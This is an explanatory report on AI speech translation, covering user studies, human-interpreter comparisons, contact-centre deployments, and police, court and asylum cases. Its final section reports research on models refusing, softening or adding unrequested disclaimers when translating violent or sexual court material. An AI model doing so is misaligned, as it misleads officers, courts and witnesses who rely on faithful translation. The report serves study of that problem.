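| White Americans | 4.06 | 3.87 | 66% |
| Black Americans | 3.68 | 3.48 | 49% |
| Hindi speakers using English | 3.76 | 3.35 | 43% |

People were fairly satisfied with translations they could not read, but every group became less satisfied after learning how the translation had worked. Hindi speakers' ratings dropped the most, and bilingual raters also gave the Hindi speakers' translations the lowest scores. Translations for Hindi-speaking men, for example, averaged 62.7 out of 100, compared with 76.4 for White American men. Hindi speakers who relied on their first impression would therefore have overestimated the system more than White Americans would.

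The gaps in usability are less certain than the gaps in translation quality. When Attanasio and colleagues adjusted for the system, the topic and each person's first rating, the overall differences between the three groups were no longer statistically significant. That adjustment may hide part of the problem, because the groups already differed in their first ratings. A gap remained among women, with adjusted scores of 4.18 for White Americans and 3.69 for Hindi speakers. Men gave similar scores across the groups despite the difference in translation quality, so the ratings seem to reflect people's expectations as well as the translations.

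Usability ratings correlated more strongly with the listener's answers (0.63) than with the bilingual's overall score (0.56). That makes sense, since someone who needs a taxi at six cares more about getting the time right than the grammar. When senders rated a translation usable, listeners answered about 91% of the questions about it correctly on average, which would still leave about one detail wrong in a request with ten important ones.

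The study used fluent sentences read aloud in quiet rooms, which are easier to translate than a complaint made from a railway platform. But the Portuguese speakers could not ask questions such as "Did you say six?", which fix many mistakes in real conversation. The systems tested were all free, downloadable models. Two of them, Voxtral Small and a cascade of the speech recogniser Whisper and the translation model Tower+, clearly beat the others. The best commercial systems of late 2026 may do better still.

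### Meaning, intent and social fit

The Portuguese speakers' questions covered facts such as names and quantities. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, added questions about tone and manners. They took 5,624 scenes from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, and had ten systems translate a line from each between these languages without going through English.

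For every scene, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a checklist averaging 16 yes-or-no questions. Some were about whether the translation kept the facts. Others covered intent, such as whether a request still worked as a request and had the right tone, or social fit, including levels of politeness and forms of address. The same model then marked the translations.

In one scene, an Indonesian speaker tells someone called Zhiya that nobody can change what happened in the past. Google Translate's Korean version keeps that meaning exactly, and it scored in the top quarter of translations on a standard automatic measure. But it passed only 2 of its 23 checklist questions, because it sounded cold where the scene called for warmth. An accurate translation can therefore fail because of its tone. One fault can also make a translation fail many questions, so a low score does not mean that most of the message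 was lost.

All ten systems did best on meaning, worse on intent and worst on social fit. The table shows average pass rates across the ten systems, with similar questions grouped.

| Translating into | Meaning | Intent | Social fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 84% | 75% | 66% |
| Bengali | 85% | 72% | 68% |
| Korean | 83% | 67% | 56% |
| Arabic | 70% | 57% | 51% |

The systems varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 89.8% of its questions overall, and two cheaper language models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash, passed between 76% and 77%. Tiny Aya, a small open model, passed 44.1%. Most of the language models beat the dedicated translation systems, but the comparison was unequal because the language models received a description of the scene and the speakers' relationship, while Google Translate and two older translation models received only the sentence. A human translator would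 also struggle to choose the right Korean verb ending without knowing whether the listener was a boss or a little brother.

Scores probably do fall from meaning to social fit, but the size of the drop is doubtful. Haznitrama and Oh had native speakers check a sample of the model's marks and found the model stricter than people. Correcting for this would raise the average score by 12 to 19 points in Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, mostly because scores on intent and social fit would rise. The native speakers knew only the language of the translation, so they could tell whether a line sounded polite but not whether the original speaker had meant to be polite.

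### Six turns of conversation

A misunderstanding early in a call could make later turns worse, so Haznitrama and Oh also tested six-turn conversations. Three language-model setups passed 92% to 94% of the questions about individual turns. The two weakest systems, Tiny Aya and the older translation model NLLB-200, passed 45% to 47%. Scores generally held steady from the first turn to the last. On questions about the whole conversation, such as whether the translation preserved its purpose, scores were 1 to 2 points lower for the three language-model setups and 2 to 4 points lower for the two weakest systems.

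The same cheaper models scored 92% to 94% on these conversations and about 76% on single lines, mostly because the conversation test was easier. Its checklists had only five or six questions per turn. In a small pilot, the same opening lines scored 22 to 24 points higher with the shorter kind of checklist than with the original kind.

The conversations were also scripted, so however bad the translation was, the next speaker gave the same reply and could not take offence, get confused or hang up. Scores were similar when language models played both speakers and wrote their replies as they went, but a model playing a customer may not react to rudeness as a real customer would.

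Remembering earlier turns helped a little, raising Flash Lite's score by 1.3 to 2.4 points in three of the six language pairs, with no clear effect in the others. It may matter more in customer service, where people often send fragments. *Findings of the WMT 2024 Shared Task on Chat Translation* (2024), a report on a competition in translating support chats, found that context from earlier turns almost always improved quality. In Spanish, "it's broken" is *está roto* for a phone and *está rota* for a lamp, so the translator has to know which one the customer bought.

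### What better instructions can fix

Companies can change an interpreter's instructions much more easily than train a new model. Haznitrama and Oh tested seven language models with four sets of instructions on about 1,090 difficult scenes. When told only to translate, the models passed 36.4% of the questions on average. A description of the scene raised this to 40.3%. Adding instructions about the purpose, audience and tone raised it to 49.0%, and a brief with information about the two cultures raised it to 51.3%.

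The 15-point gain is partly due to the simplest instructions, which told the models to translate "directly and literally" and not to adapt the tone. Following them led the models to fail many questions about tone. The gain also varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 40.3% to 75.2%, but Tiny Aya rose only from 25.9% to 30.2%. Flash Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash did worse with the cultural brief than with the shorter instructions about purpose and tone.

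The cultural brief gives the model more freedom than a professional interpreter has. It encourages liberal translation and instructs the model to spell out implied cultural information, with any clarification in brackets. A reader can see the brackets, but a person listening to a synthetic voice might mistake the clarification for the speaker's own words, which the medical interpreters' code guards against. A translation could therefore score higher on social fit while being less faithful, and the checklist might not penalise the loss of faithfulness.

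### Do these failures change what people do?

A change of tone matters less if both people still get what they came for. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) looked at outcomes in a version of the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and move armies. Copies of one language model played all seven countries. Four wrote in English and three in German, French or Arabic, and one of five small models translated between the two groups.

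Across 75 games, an automatic score of translation quality barely predicted how often the players' orders failed or their armies clashed. Particular mistakes were more closely linked to these problems. The translators turned "disarmament" into "armament" 46 times, and games with more of these reversals had more failed orders and more clashes. The correlations of 0.32 and 0.34 are modest, accounting for about a tenth of the variation, and a translator that made this mistake may have made others too.

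In Mohammed and colleagues' games between software players, changes in tone did not clearly do harm. Translation from German into English sometimes made messages more formal, for example by replacing "Let's stick to the deal" with talk of mutual interest. Games with more of these shifts had slightly fewer failed orders, though the link could be chance. Software players can't be offended, so the study is better evidence about reversed facts than about rudeness. On a customer-service call, turning "I don't want a replacement" into "I want a replacement" would probably matter more than the wrong level of politeness.

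### How the systems compare with human interpreters

Human interpreters also lose details and tone, especially when they speak while listening. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, compared 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students with five commercial systems, including those in Microsoft Teams and Tencent Meeting. All of them interpreted the same English recordings into Chinese.

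One recording was a prepared speech on AI by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. The other was an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Ding and a second expert counted errors, with five minor errors equal to one major error:

score = major errors + (minor errors ÷ 5)

A lower score is better. For example, five major errors and ten minor ones give a score of 7. Ding split each recording into two parts and labeled the systems with letters instead of product names. The table shows how many of the 26 people each system beat.

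| System | Speech, part 1 | Speech, part 2 | Interview, part 1 | Interview, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 22 | 21 | 3 | 6 |
| E | 19 | 16 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 18 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

System B did better than most of the human interpreters on the speech but worse than most on the interview. Ordinary conversation is much more like the interview, with its repetitions, changes of direction and short replies. The choice of product also mattered a lot, since two of the five systems did worse than every human on both recordings.

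People and machines made different mistakes even when their totals were similar. In the second part of the speech, System B made four major errors of meaning, compared with an average of 1.2 for the eight best interpreters. Those interpreters each left out about six minor details, while System B left out none. Ding points out that a distortion can leave listeners believing something false, whereas an omission leaves them knowing less. Ding did not test this on listeners, and an interpreter's omission can also do harm if the missing detail is a deadline or a fee.

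Some distortions were severe. When the guest said "thank you for having me" and the interviewer replied "Not at all", System B merged the two turns and thanked someone for not making the guest attend in person. Another system misheard "engineering leads" as "engineering leaks" and told listeners about leaked engineering information. Four of the five systems took "march", meaning steady progress, for the month. None of the human interpreters made the "Not at all" or "march" mistakes.

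Better speech recognition would not fix all of these errors. Ding traced four of System B's five major errors in the second part of the speech to recognition errors visible in its English transcript, but only about two of its 11 major errors in the first part of the interview. For the others in the interview, the transcript showed no sign that a recognition error was the cause.

The study used only one recording of each kind. The interview was also faster than the speech, at about 170 words a minute against 140, so the difference may not come only from the lack of a script. Half of the human performances used a live transcript, but the pattern was the same when those performances were excluded. On a phone call, the software can receive each person's voice separately, which should make it less likely to run two speakers together, but this doesn't apply when two people share one phone at a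 shop counter.

Ding disagrees with Züfle and colleagues about whether translations should keep hesitations. Ding faults systems that copy every "you know" and "I think" into Chinese, because the result is hard to follow. Züfle and colleagues want translations to keep hesitations where possible and let the listener decide what they mean, though they accept that live interpreting often calls for fluent speech. Some hesitations carry part of the message. If a customer says, "Well, I suppose I could take the voucher," and the agent hears, "I'll take the voucher," the translation has turned a reluctant maybe into an agreement. An interpreter could leave out an "um" but keep "I suppose".

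### What contact centres have reported

Contact centres began to adopt live voice translation on a larger scale in 2026. The translation company DeepL has sold them a voice service since February, according to its *How real-time translation powers borderless, fast-moving contact center teams*. In June, 8×8, which sells phone systems to businesses, introduced a similar feature in 13 languages. The feature plays the customer's voice softly under the translation so the agent can hear the tone, according to CXM's *New 8×8 Capability Lets Contact Center Agents, Customers Speak Different Languages* (2026). This could help agents recognise anger or distress, although they may misread the intonation of an unfamiliar language.

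Zendesk, a large maker of customer-service software, announced its own version in September. It lets companies send a caller to an agent who knows about billing or fraud, whatever language the caller speaks. Fisher (2026), in *Can Zendesk Cut Multilingual Contact Center Costs With AI?*, reports that selected customers could try it from October, in 13 languages. Zendesk's documentation warns that quality and delay may vary with the language, accent, sound quality and network. Fisher notes that callers accept a delay more easily when checking an order than when disputing a payment.

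The trial version does not work on transferred calls or calls with more than two people. Difficult complaints often go to a second agent or a manager, so for now the feature stops working where a misunderstanding may do the most harm. Supervisors also can't listen in or join while translation is on, so a bilingual supervisor can't catch a mistake during the call.

Companies have published sales claims, but there are no good public figures on how many translated calls lead to a dispute, an unwanted order or a promise the company did not mean to make. A small change in translation could create such a promise. If an agent says, "I can ask about a refund," and the customer hears, "I can give you a refund," the customer has good reason to complain when no money arrives.

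The accuracy figures that companies do advertise are hard to interpret. *Real-Time Digital*, from the outsourcing company Alorica, offers live translation as a replacement for interpreter services. It cites accuracy above 97%, but that figure is for large events and webinars, which are more like Sunak's speech than a complaint call. Transcom's *digital operations definition and implementation* also reports 97%, for a video-streaming client, with no fall in customer satisfaction. If 97% means the share of sentences translated correctly, a call of 60 sentences would contain about two wrong ones. Steady satisfaction is reassuring about the service in general, but customers, like the patients in the California clinic study, can't rate errors they haven't noticed.

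Companies that do check their translations may also be using a poor measure. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) reports that a standard translation metric reached only 49.7% accuracy on 300 support chats, compared with 84.8% for a system of several model judges. The test used written chats, and LinkedIn's later trial with live customers covered its whole support system, so that trial does not show how translation affected the outcome.

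An AI interpreter should often be compared with having no conversation at all, because a caller whose language no agent speaks may be transferred, have to wait for a call back or get no help. For tracking a parcel, an imperfect interpreter could well be better than that. In a dispute, much depends on which audio the company keeps. Salivio (2026), in *Zendesk adds real-time voice translation for contact centres*, reports that administrators can keep the original audio, the translated audio or both. If a company keeps only the translation, nobody can later establish whether the agent promised a refund or the interpreter introduced the promise by mistake.

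## What goes wrong when police, courts and asylum officers rely on AI interpreting?

In police and immigration work, a small translation error can decide the outcome of a case. US judges have thrown out drug evidence because a driver may not have understood an app's translation of a request to search. Another US judge rejected an Afghan woman's asylum claim after software changed "I" to "we" in her statement. Most documented cases involve tools from 2023 or earlier, and several involve written documents instead of live speech.

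Wording matters more in police, court and asylum interviews than in a shop or a clinic. US police can search a car without a warrant if the driver agrees, but the agreement doesn't count unless the driver understood the question. Asylum officers and judges compare what an applicant said at different times, and may treat differences as a sign of lying. Often the file contains only the English version, so a judge who reads it months later can't check it against the person's own words.

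### "Can I search the car?"

At about three in the morning on 21 September 2017, Kansas state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora on a highway because his car had a suspended registration. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. According to Judge Carlos Murguia's ruling in *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the screen and answered aloud. The software did not have to recognise any speech, so speech recognition could not have caused any errors.

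Wolting testified that he typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed to his eyes and then to the car. By his account, Cruz-Zamora said "yeah, yeah, go". Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

Google Translate rendered the first version in Spanish as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" *Buscar* means to look for something, and Google Translate translated the question back into English as "Can I find the car?" An officer who spoke Spanish would more likely have used *registrar* or *revisar*. One professional interpreter told the court that the phrase was literally correct but not the question Wolting meant to ask. Another said that a Spanish speaker would not put it quite that way.

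The patrol car's camera picked up Cruz-Zamora's voice and the sound of typing, but nothing recorded the words on the screen. The court therefore knew what Google Translate produced for the question Wolting remembered typing, but not what Cruz-Zamora read. On the recording, Cruz-Zamora says he doesn't understand, Wolting types again, and Cruz-Zamora answers, "Ah, okay. Yeah… yeah. Go. Yes." Nobody could establish what he was agreeing to. One of the interpreters counted nine times during the stop when he said he did not understand.

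In June 2018 Murguia ruled that the government had not shown that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and barred the drugs from evidence. Prosecutors had argued that Wolting relied on Google in good faith, and that someone who speaks no Spanish could not check a human interpreter's version either. Murguia did not dispute the second point, but Wolting had other options and had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable. Murguia thought an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal.

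A year earlier, a federal court in Texas had reached the opposite result in a case involving the same verb. The trooper had used Google Translate to look up how to ask for consent, and said "Puedo buscar" to a driver called Salas Antuna. Grosdidier recounts in *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way* (2019) that the trooper had also asked in English, "Can I look? Can I search?", and pointed to his eyes. The driver opened the boot. Murguia considered this the important difference because it suggested that Salas Antuna had understood the English.

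### When the officer's own words are unclear

In another case that led to a search, Pennsylvania trooper Jeremy Hoy stopped Vismani Carmenates, who spoke only Spanish, in December 2018. They talked by passing Hoy's phone back and forth with Google Translate running. If either paused mid-sentence, the app stopped recording and began to translate. It left many of Carmenates's answers untranslated and turned some long ones into short nonsense. One came out partly as "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". There was a large toy bear in the back of the car, so he was probably explaining who it was for.

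Hoy then used the app to ask if he could "see" the luggage. Carmenates said "sí" and took out a suitcase, but Hoy pointed to a different bag, which contained marijuana. He eventually found about 39 pounds. Hoy had a Spanish consent form in his patrol car but did not use it.

A nine-judge panel of the Pennsylvania Superior Court upheld a lower court's decision to exclude the marijuana. Writing for the court in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates*, Dubow (2021) criticised the trooper, Hoy, for saying "see" when he could have said "search" or "look inside". The ambiguity came from his wording, not from the app. An interpreter who followed the professional codes would have translated "see" as "see", though a careful one might have asked what he meant. Better translation software would therefore not have made the consent valid, though using the form might have.

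The translation was only part of the case. Hoy also kept Carmenates standing in the cold without a coat and never told him that he could refuse. Even so, a smaller panel of the same court found the consent valid in 2020. The court later withdrew that decision and heard the case again.

Courts sometimes allow evidence even when they find the translation inadequate. In October 2021, a federal judge in Pennsylvania agreed that Google Translate was not good enough for obtaining consent but refused to suppress a large package of fentanyl, according to Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication*.

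These rulings can't show how often drivers misunderstand the question, because all of them arose after an officer found drugs and the defendant had a reason to challenge the search. A driver who misunderstood but drove home after the officer found nothing would have little reason to go to court.

### Body cameras that translate

Since 2025, some US police officers have been able to translate conversations with their body cameras instead of a phone. Axon added translation to one of its body camera models as part of a voice assistant, announced in *Axon Assistant* (2025). According to Axon's *Bridging language barriers with Real-Time Translation*, the officer double-presses a button and the camera speaks each person's words in the other's language. It supports more than 50 languages and can detect which one is being spoken.

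Police departments have adopted AI interpreting quickly. Virginia Beach planned to give it to every officer (*Va. Police Department to Roll Out Real-Time Language Translators*, 2025). Norwalk, Connecticut, began a 90-day trial in January 2026, after which it would cost $82,000 a year (*Conn. Police Chief*, 2026). In June, CBS News described Stockton as one of the first major cities in California to use the technology (*Stockton police roll out AI-powered body cameras that translate over 50 languages*, 2026). More than 300 officers there have the translating body cameras, according to a Ukrainian summary of the CBS story (InternetUA, *У США поліцейські отримали бодікамери зі ШІ, які можуть перекласти розмови*, 2026).

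An officer in Redmond, Washington, used an AI bodycam to speak Portuguese to a driver he had stopped for using his phone. The driver got a ticket, and KIRO 7's *Redmond officer uses A.I. bodycam to translate at traffic stop* (2026), based on a video the police department had posted, called it "a rather normal encounter". The stop is some evidence that the tool is good enough for writing a ticket, but a smooth conversation doesn't show that the Portuguese was accurate.

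Axon says the tool is suitable for low-stakes encounters and does not replace certified human translators. Its product manager expects people to understand each other's "main intent" in the vast majority of cases. Understanding the main intent is enough for giving directions, but the Kansas court required consent to be unequivocal and specific. Axon also lists traffic stops as an ideal use, and Cruz-Zamora and Carmenates were both stopped while driving. Hoy asked about the luggage roughly 12 minutes into the stop. An officer would have to notice when a routine conversation was turning into a search, and then switch to a human interpreter or a written form.

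Stockton's police chief told reporters that the cameras could help officers get information that saves lives when there is no time to wait for an interpreter. An imperfect translation of where an attacker went may well be better than none. However, Axon says the tool works best where two people can talk without raising their voices, which is unlikely at a violent scene.

The cameras do fix one problem from the Kansas case. Turning on translation automatically starts a recording, so a human interpreter can later compare what both people said with the camera's translations. This could show that a driver never agreed to a search, though the search would already have taken place.

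Automatic transcripts of these recordings may introduce new mistakes. Eric Piza and Savannah Reid of Northeastern University tested AI transcription of body-camera footage and found that the software got most of the words right but had trouble tracking who was speaking (Northeastern Global News, *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?*, 2026). They did not test translated conversations, which could be harder because the camera's synthetic voice speaks for both people. If a transcript attributed the officer's translated question to the driver, the officer's suggestion could look like the driver's admission.

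The same article describes a report that AI software drafted from a recording in Heber City, Utah, in January 2026. *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, and the report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. One wrong speaker label in a long transcript is much easier to miss than an error that obvious.

### How a translation can change an asylum claim

Asylum seekers usually tell their story more than once, in interviews, in a written application and sometimes in court. A different person or program may translate each version. If one of them makes a mistake, the applicant can seem to have changed her story.

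A US judge rejected the asylum claim of a Pashto-speaking refugee from Afghanistan because she said in interviews that she had been alone during a particular event, while her written statement seemed to place other people there. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) reports that Uma Mirkhail, a translator with the network Respond Crisis Translation, reviewed the documents in 2020 and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we". "We" would have read naturally in English, so a judge who saw only the English had no reason to suspect the translation.

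Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* describes another asylum seeker, who had suffered abuse by "mi jefe". The phrase literally means "my boss" but is also a common colloquial term for "my father". A literal translation would turn violence at home into violence by an employer, which could lead to a quite different asylum claim.

The Japan Times (2023) also reports mistakes such as names translated as months and events placed at the wrong time. In one case, lawyers missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse because their translation app kept breaking down and they ran out of time.

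In a lawsuit reported by News from the States, US immigration agents are accused of questioning a deaf man from Mongolia, named Avirmed, without a lawyer or a sign language interpreter. They tried to use Google Translate to ask whether he was afraid to go back. According to the complaint, they identified his sponsor as a daughter named Virginia Washington, but he has no daughter, and his sponsor is his sister, who lives in Virginia. If he later told a judge the truth, he could seem to contradict himself. This is one side's account, and no speech translation app could have replaced the sign language interpreter he needed.

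Even an accurate translation can leave out cues that officers consider. Distress, confusion and hesitation are often central in asylum interviews, according to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. If a synthetic voice delivers a frightened person's halting answer smoothly, an officer listening mainly to the English may miss the fear.

There is no good estimate of how common these mistakes are. Muhammed Yaseen, a translator quoted by Rest of World, predicted that at least 40% of decisions on Afghan claims would be wrong if they relied on machines, but he had not counted cases. The policy analyst Aliya Bhatia told the Taipei Times (2023) that a lack of transparency made it unclear how widely US immigration authorities used such tools.

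Many of the examples come from Respond Crisis Translation, whose members see cases that have already gone wrong and provide the human alternative. Several articles describe the same "I" to "we" case, which can make one case look like many. Current models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind than the tools of 2020 did, at least in languages with plenty of training material.

### Documents are easier to check than live speech

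Mirkhail could find the changed pronoun because the documents still existed. In October 2026, a British judge caught a different kind of mistake in a letter supporting an asylum appeal. Near the end, the letter contained a chatbot's offer to change it, beginning "If you would like it adapted to a formal affidavit format". According to Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, the witness explained that he had written the letter in Arabic and had ChatGPT translate it, and that his daughter had compared the two versions. Neither the daughter nor the solicitors who filed the letter had removed the chatbot's sentence. Nobody argued that the witness's evidence should count for less because of the AI translation.

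The Superior Court of Orange County, California, uses a more formal check, in which people review an AI tool's translations of court documents. A reviewer can take time over a difficult sentence and correct it before anyone relies on it. By the time anyone could correct a live interpreter, the judge or jury has heard the translation and the lawyer has probably asked the next question based on it.

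Access to the original text protects against a mistranslation only if someone reads it. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker and questioned him for several hours after Facebook's automatic translation turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, under a photo of him beside a bulldozer. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a blog by a professional interpreter, cites contemporary reports that no Arabic-speaking officer had checked the post before the arrest.

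### Human errors and interpreter shortages

Human interpreters also make serious mistakes in court. In a trial at the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, lawyers argued that interpreting errors had distorted an Arabic-speaking witness's evidence. According to Open Forum's *Lost in translation* (2026), there were more than 200 errors, and the trial continued only after a second interpreter helped correct the transcripts.

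We can't turn 200 errors into an error rate without knowing how much the witness said. The professionals in the California clinic study got about a quarter of segments wrong, mostly without serious consequences, so 200 errors over several days of evidence might not be unusual. There appears to be no large study of how often live AI interpreters make mistakes in court, so an AI interpreter might have made 20 errors with that witness, or 2,000. The remedy used in Victoria could work for AI errors too, as long as the court kept a recording of the Arabic.

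Courts can't always find a qualified interpreter. Australian courts may need interpreters for hundreds of languages, and Sandra Hale, who researches legal interpreting at the University of New South Wales, told Open Forum that untrained people sometimes fill in. In the United States, the Los Angeles Times' *Study* (2024) reported that a Homeland Security office received 208 allegations about language access in immigration detention over five years. That count, about 42 a year, may be low because people who can't communicate with the staff may also find it hard to complain.

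A Mandarin-speaking man in San Francisco's immigration court learned through a machine translator that officers were going to arrest him, according to Respond Crisis Translation's *Unlawful arrest of Chinese asylum seeker forced to rely on Google Translate*. The group, which campaigns for language rights, reports that nobody in the courtroom spoke Mandarin, but it does not say the software mistranslated anything. Even a perfect translation of the judge's words would not have given him a lawyer who could advise him in Mandarin.

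Officers sometimes don't know that an interpreter is available. In Kansas, Wolting told the court he had not known he could call one.

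## When does a model soften, annotate or refuse what a speaker said?

When a speaker swears, makes a threat or describes violence, a language model may refuse to translate, add a warning or choose milder words. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on some of the most disturbing passages in Swiss criminal rulings. Two models refused about 7% of the translations. Another almost never refused but added a warning to more than a quarter. Refusals are much rarer in everyday text. There are no comparable figures for softening, which is harder to notice and may well be more common.

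### How safety measures get into a translation

Guardrails, whether trained into a model or added as separate filters, are meant to block threats, slurs and explicit sexual material. An interpreter has to produce such language whenever a speaker uses it, but guardrails don't always distinguish the speaker's words from the model's own.

Suppose a woman tells a police officer through an AI interpreter, "He said he'd slit my throat." If the model refuses to translate this, the officer hears "I can't translate that" or nothing. Both can tell that something has gone wrong, and the officer can call a human interpreter. If the model adds a disclaimer, the officer hears the threat and then an odd remark about distressing content. But if the model softens the threat to "He said he'd hurt me", the officer has no reason to question the translation. He may treat the case as less urgent and write the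 weaker threat in his report.

People can also mistake a refusal for a translation. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual safety filter, reports that during the preparation of its training data, a model refused in Swahili to translate a harmful text. A check that looked for English refusal phrases let the refusal through with a harmless label. In a clinic, a doctor might hear "I can't discuss that" in the interpreter's usual voice and assume the patient said it.

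Some swear words disappear before translation begins. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Azure speech recognition service can replace profanity with asterisks, remove it or leave it in, and it uses asterisks by default. Amazon's documentation for its translation service describes a similar mask, which customers have to switch on. In a cascade, if the transcript is masked, the translation step has to guess the missing word or skip it, even if the speaker said it clearly. A company that knows about the setting can fix this by changing it.

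### Severe passages from Swiss criminal cases

Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court runs language models on its own computers to help staff draft translations and summaries. The staff know the languages, so they can check the drafts. The court's criminal cases often involve detailed descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. The models sometimes refuse to process this material or add warnings nobody asked for.

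To measure this, Wuhrmann and colleagues, one of whom works at the court, built a test called TF-RefusalBench. They collected more than 15,000 documents from the court's criminal division and kept 648 long paragraphs that contained at least one word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms. Three language models compared these paragraphs in pairs, and the researchers kept the 100 that ranked most severe. Of these, 89 concerned sexual content or offences against minors, and 11 physical violence.

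The originals were in German or French. The researchers used Grok-4.3, a model with weak safeguards, to produce the missing versions in German, French, Italian and English, because most mainstream models refused to translate some of the passages. The benchmark pairs each of the resulting 400 texts with 13 requests, for a total of 5,200 prompts, of which 2,400 ask for a translation and the rest for a summary. Each of the five models answered every prompt three times. Three other language models judged by majority vote whether each answer contained a refusal or a disclaimer.

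| Model | Translations refused | Translations with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 26.5% |

Gemma's disclaimers could do real damage in court, but a buyer who compared only refusals would miss this, because Gemma and Qwen look almost equally suitable on that measure. In the paper's illustration of a disclaimer, the model calls the events in the passage "a horrific act of sexual abuse". If a live interpreter said that after a witness's answer, jurors might think the witness had said it, or that someone had already decided the accused was guilty.

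The results also depended on the language that the model was translating into.

| Response | Into German | Into French | Into Italian | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama refused | 1.9% | 13.6% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-OSS refused | 6.6% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama added a disclaimer | 11.7% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 12.8% |
| Apertus added a disclaimer | 3.9% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 20.4% |
| Gemma added a disclaimer | 21.4% | 23.4% | 20.2% | 41.2% |

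Wuhrmann and colleagues think the differences come from developers applying safety training unevenly across languages, since no single language caused the most trouble for every model. In a two-way conversation interpreted by Gemma, an English-speaking officer might therefore hear twice as many warnings as the Italian-speaking witness, and neither would know what the other was hearing.

Llama and GPT-OSS also refused more often when the instructions were in the same language as the disturbing passage. The odds of a refusal were about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS. An interpreting product that always instructs its model in English might therefore refuse an English speaker's words more often than the other person's, though nobody appears to have tested this in live conversation.

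Refusals and disclaimers also depended partly on chance. Across all five models and both tasks, 18.9% of the prompts produced at least one refusal or disclaimer in three attempts, but only 6.0% did so in all three. A speaker may therefore get a refused sentence translated by repeating it. But a company that tests a difficult sentence once and gets a good translation learns little about how the model will handle it next time.

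Wuhrmann and colleagues stress that these percentages aren't failure rates for an ordinary day in court, because they deliberately chose the worst passages. The models also worked with written paragraphs of more than 1,000 characters, whereas a live interpreter translates short turns and may have little context. The benchmark can't show whether these differences make refusals more or less likely. But some interviews consist largely of material as severe as the benchmark's. If the written rates carried over to an interview with 20 such answers, Llama would refuse about one and Gemma would add a warning to about five.

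### Can better instructions prevent refusals?

The researchers gave Llama one sentence of context, "You are an assistant at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court", followed by the court's names in other languages. This halved the refusals and reduced the disclaimers. Refusals fell further when the sentence was in the same language as the request.

A much longer prompt worked less well against refusals and mainly reduced the disclaimers. It explained that the documents might be violent or explicit, gave the model permission to reproduce them, and told it not to refuse, soften or add warnings. Mentioning disturbing content may itself make a model more cautious. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, saw something similar when they asked Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and older model, to translate social media posts. It refused up to 3% of the posts in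 any one collection when given a plain request, and up to 8% when given detailed guidelines that included keeping the swear words.

The court prompt needs more testing before anyone relies on it. Wuhrmann and colleagues tried it only on Llama, with 500 prompts run once each. They chose half of these prompts because Llama had already refused them or added a disclaimer. Since Llama's behaviour varies between attempts, it would have responded to some of them without a refusal or disclaimer on another try, even with no court prompt. The comparison is fair only if the researchers also reran them without it.

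They also altered Llama itself so that it no longer refused. It translated almost as well as before but was much more likely to help with harmful requests. That may be manageable on a court's internal system, but it is a serious drawback in an app that anyone can download.

Training a model specifically to translate may be a better solution. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, further trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary translation examples. Afterwards, an automatic detector found fewer refusals in all 17 languages tested. People checked a sample of texts in five languages that the original model seemed to have refused, and the retrained model had translated every one. The detector made mistakes, though, and only 40% of the apparent refusals in the Levantine Arabic sample were real. The study did not measure whether the extra training weakened the model's other safeguards.

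### Refusals in everyday text

Refusals are uncommon when the subject is ordinary. In *MultiSlav*, Kot, Koszowski and colleagues (2025) had two commercial models from March 2024 translate 997 standard test sentences between English and four Slavic languages, in every direction. GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of the translations and Google's PaLM-2 for 0.12%. The missing sentences involved subjects such as drugs, explosives, killing or sex. One model translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" into Polish but blocked the Czech translation.

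The rate was lower still in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which describes 17,495 attempts to translate sentences from African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, into standard English. A safety filter blocked ten attempts, mostly because of violent insults or sexual content about minors. The model added a comment to another five. One comment correctly explained that "ion" was an informal spelling of "I don't", but the writer had not said this.

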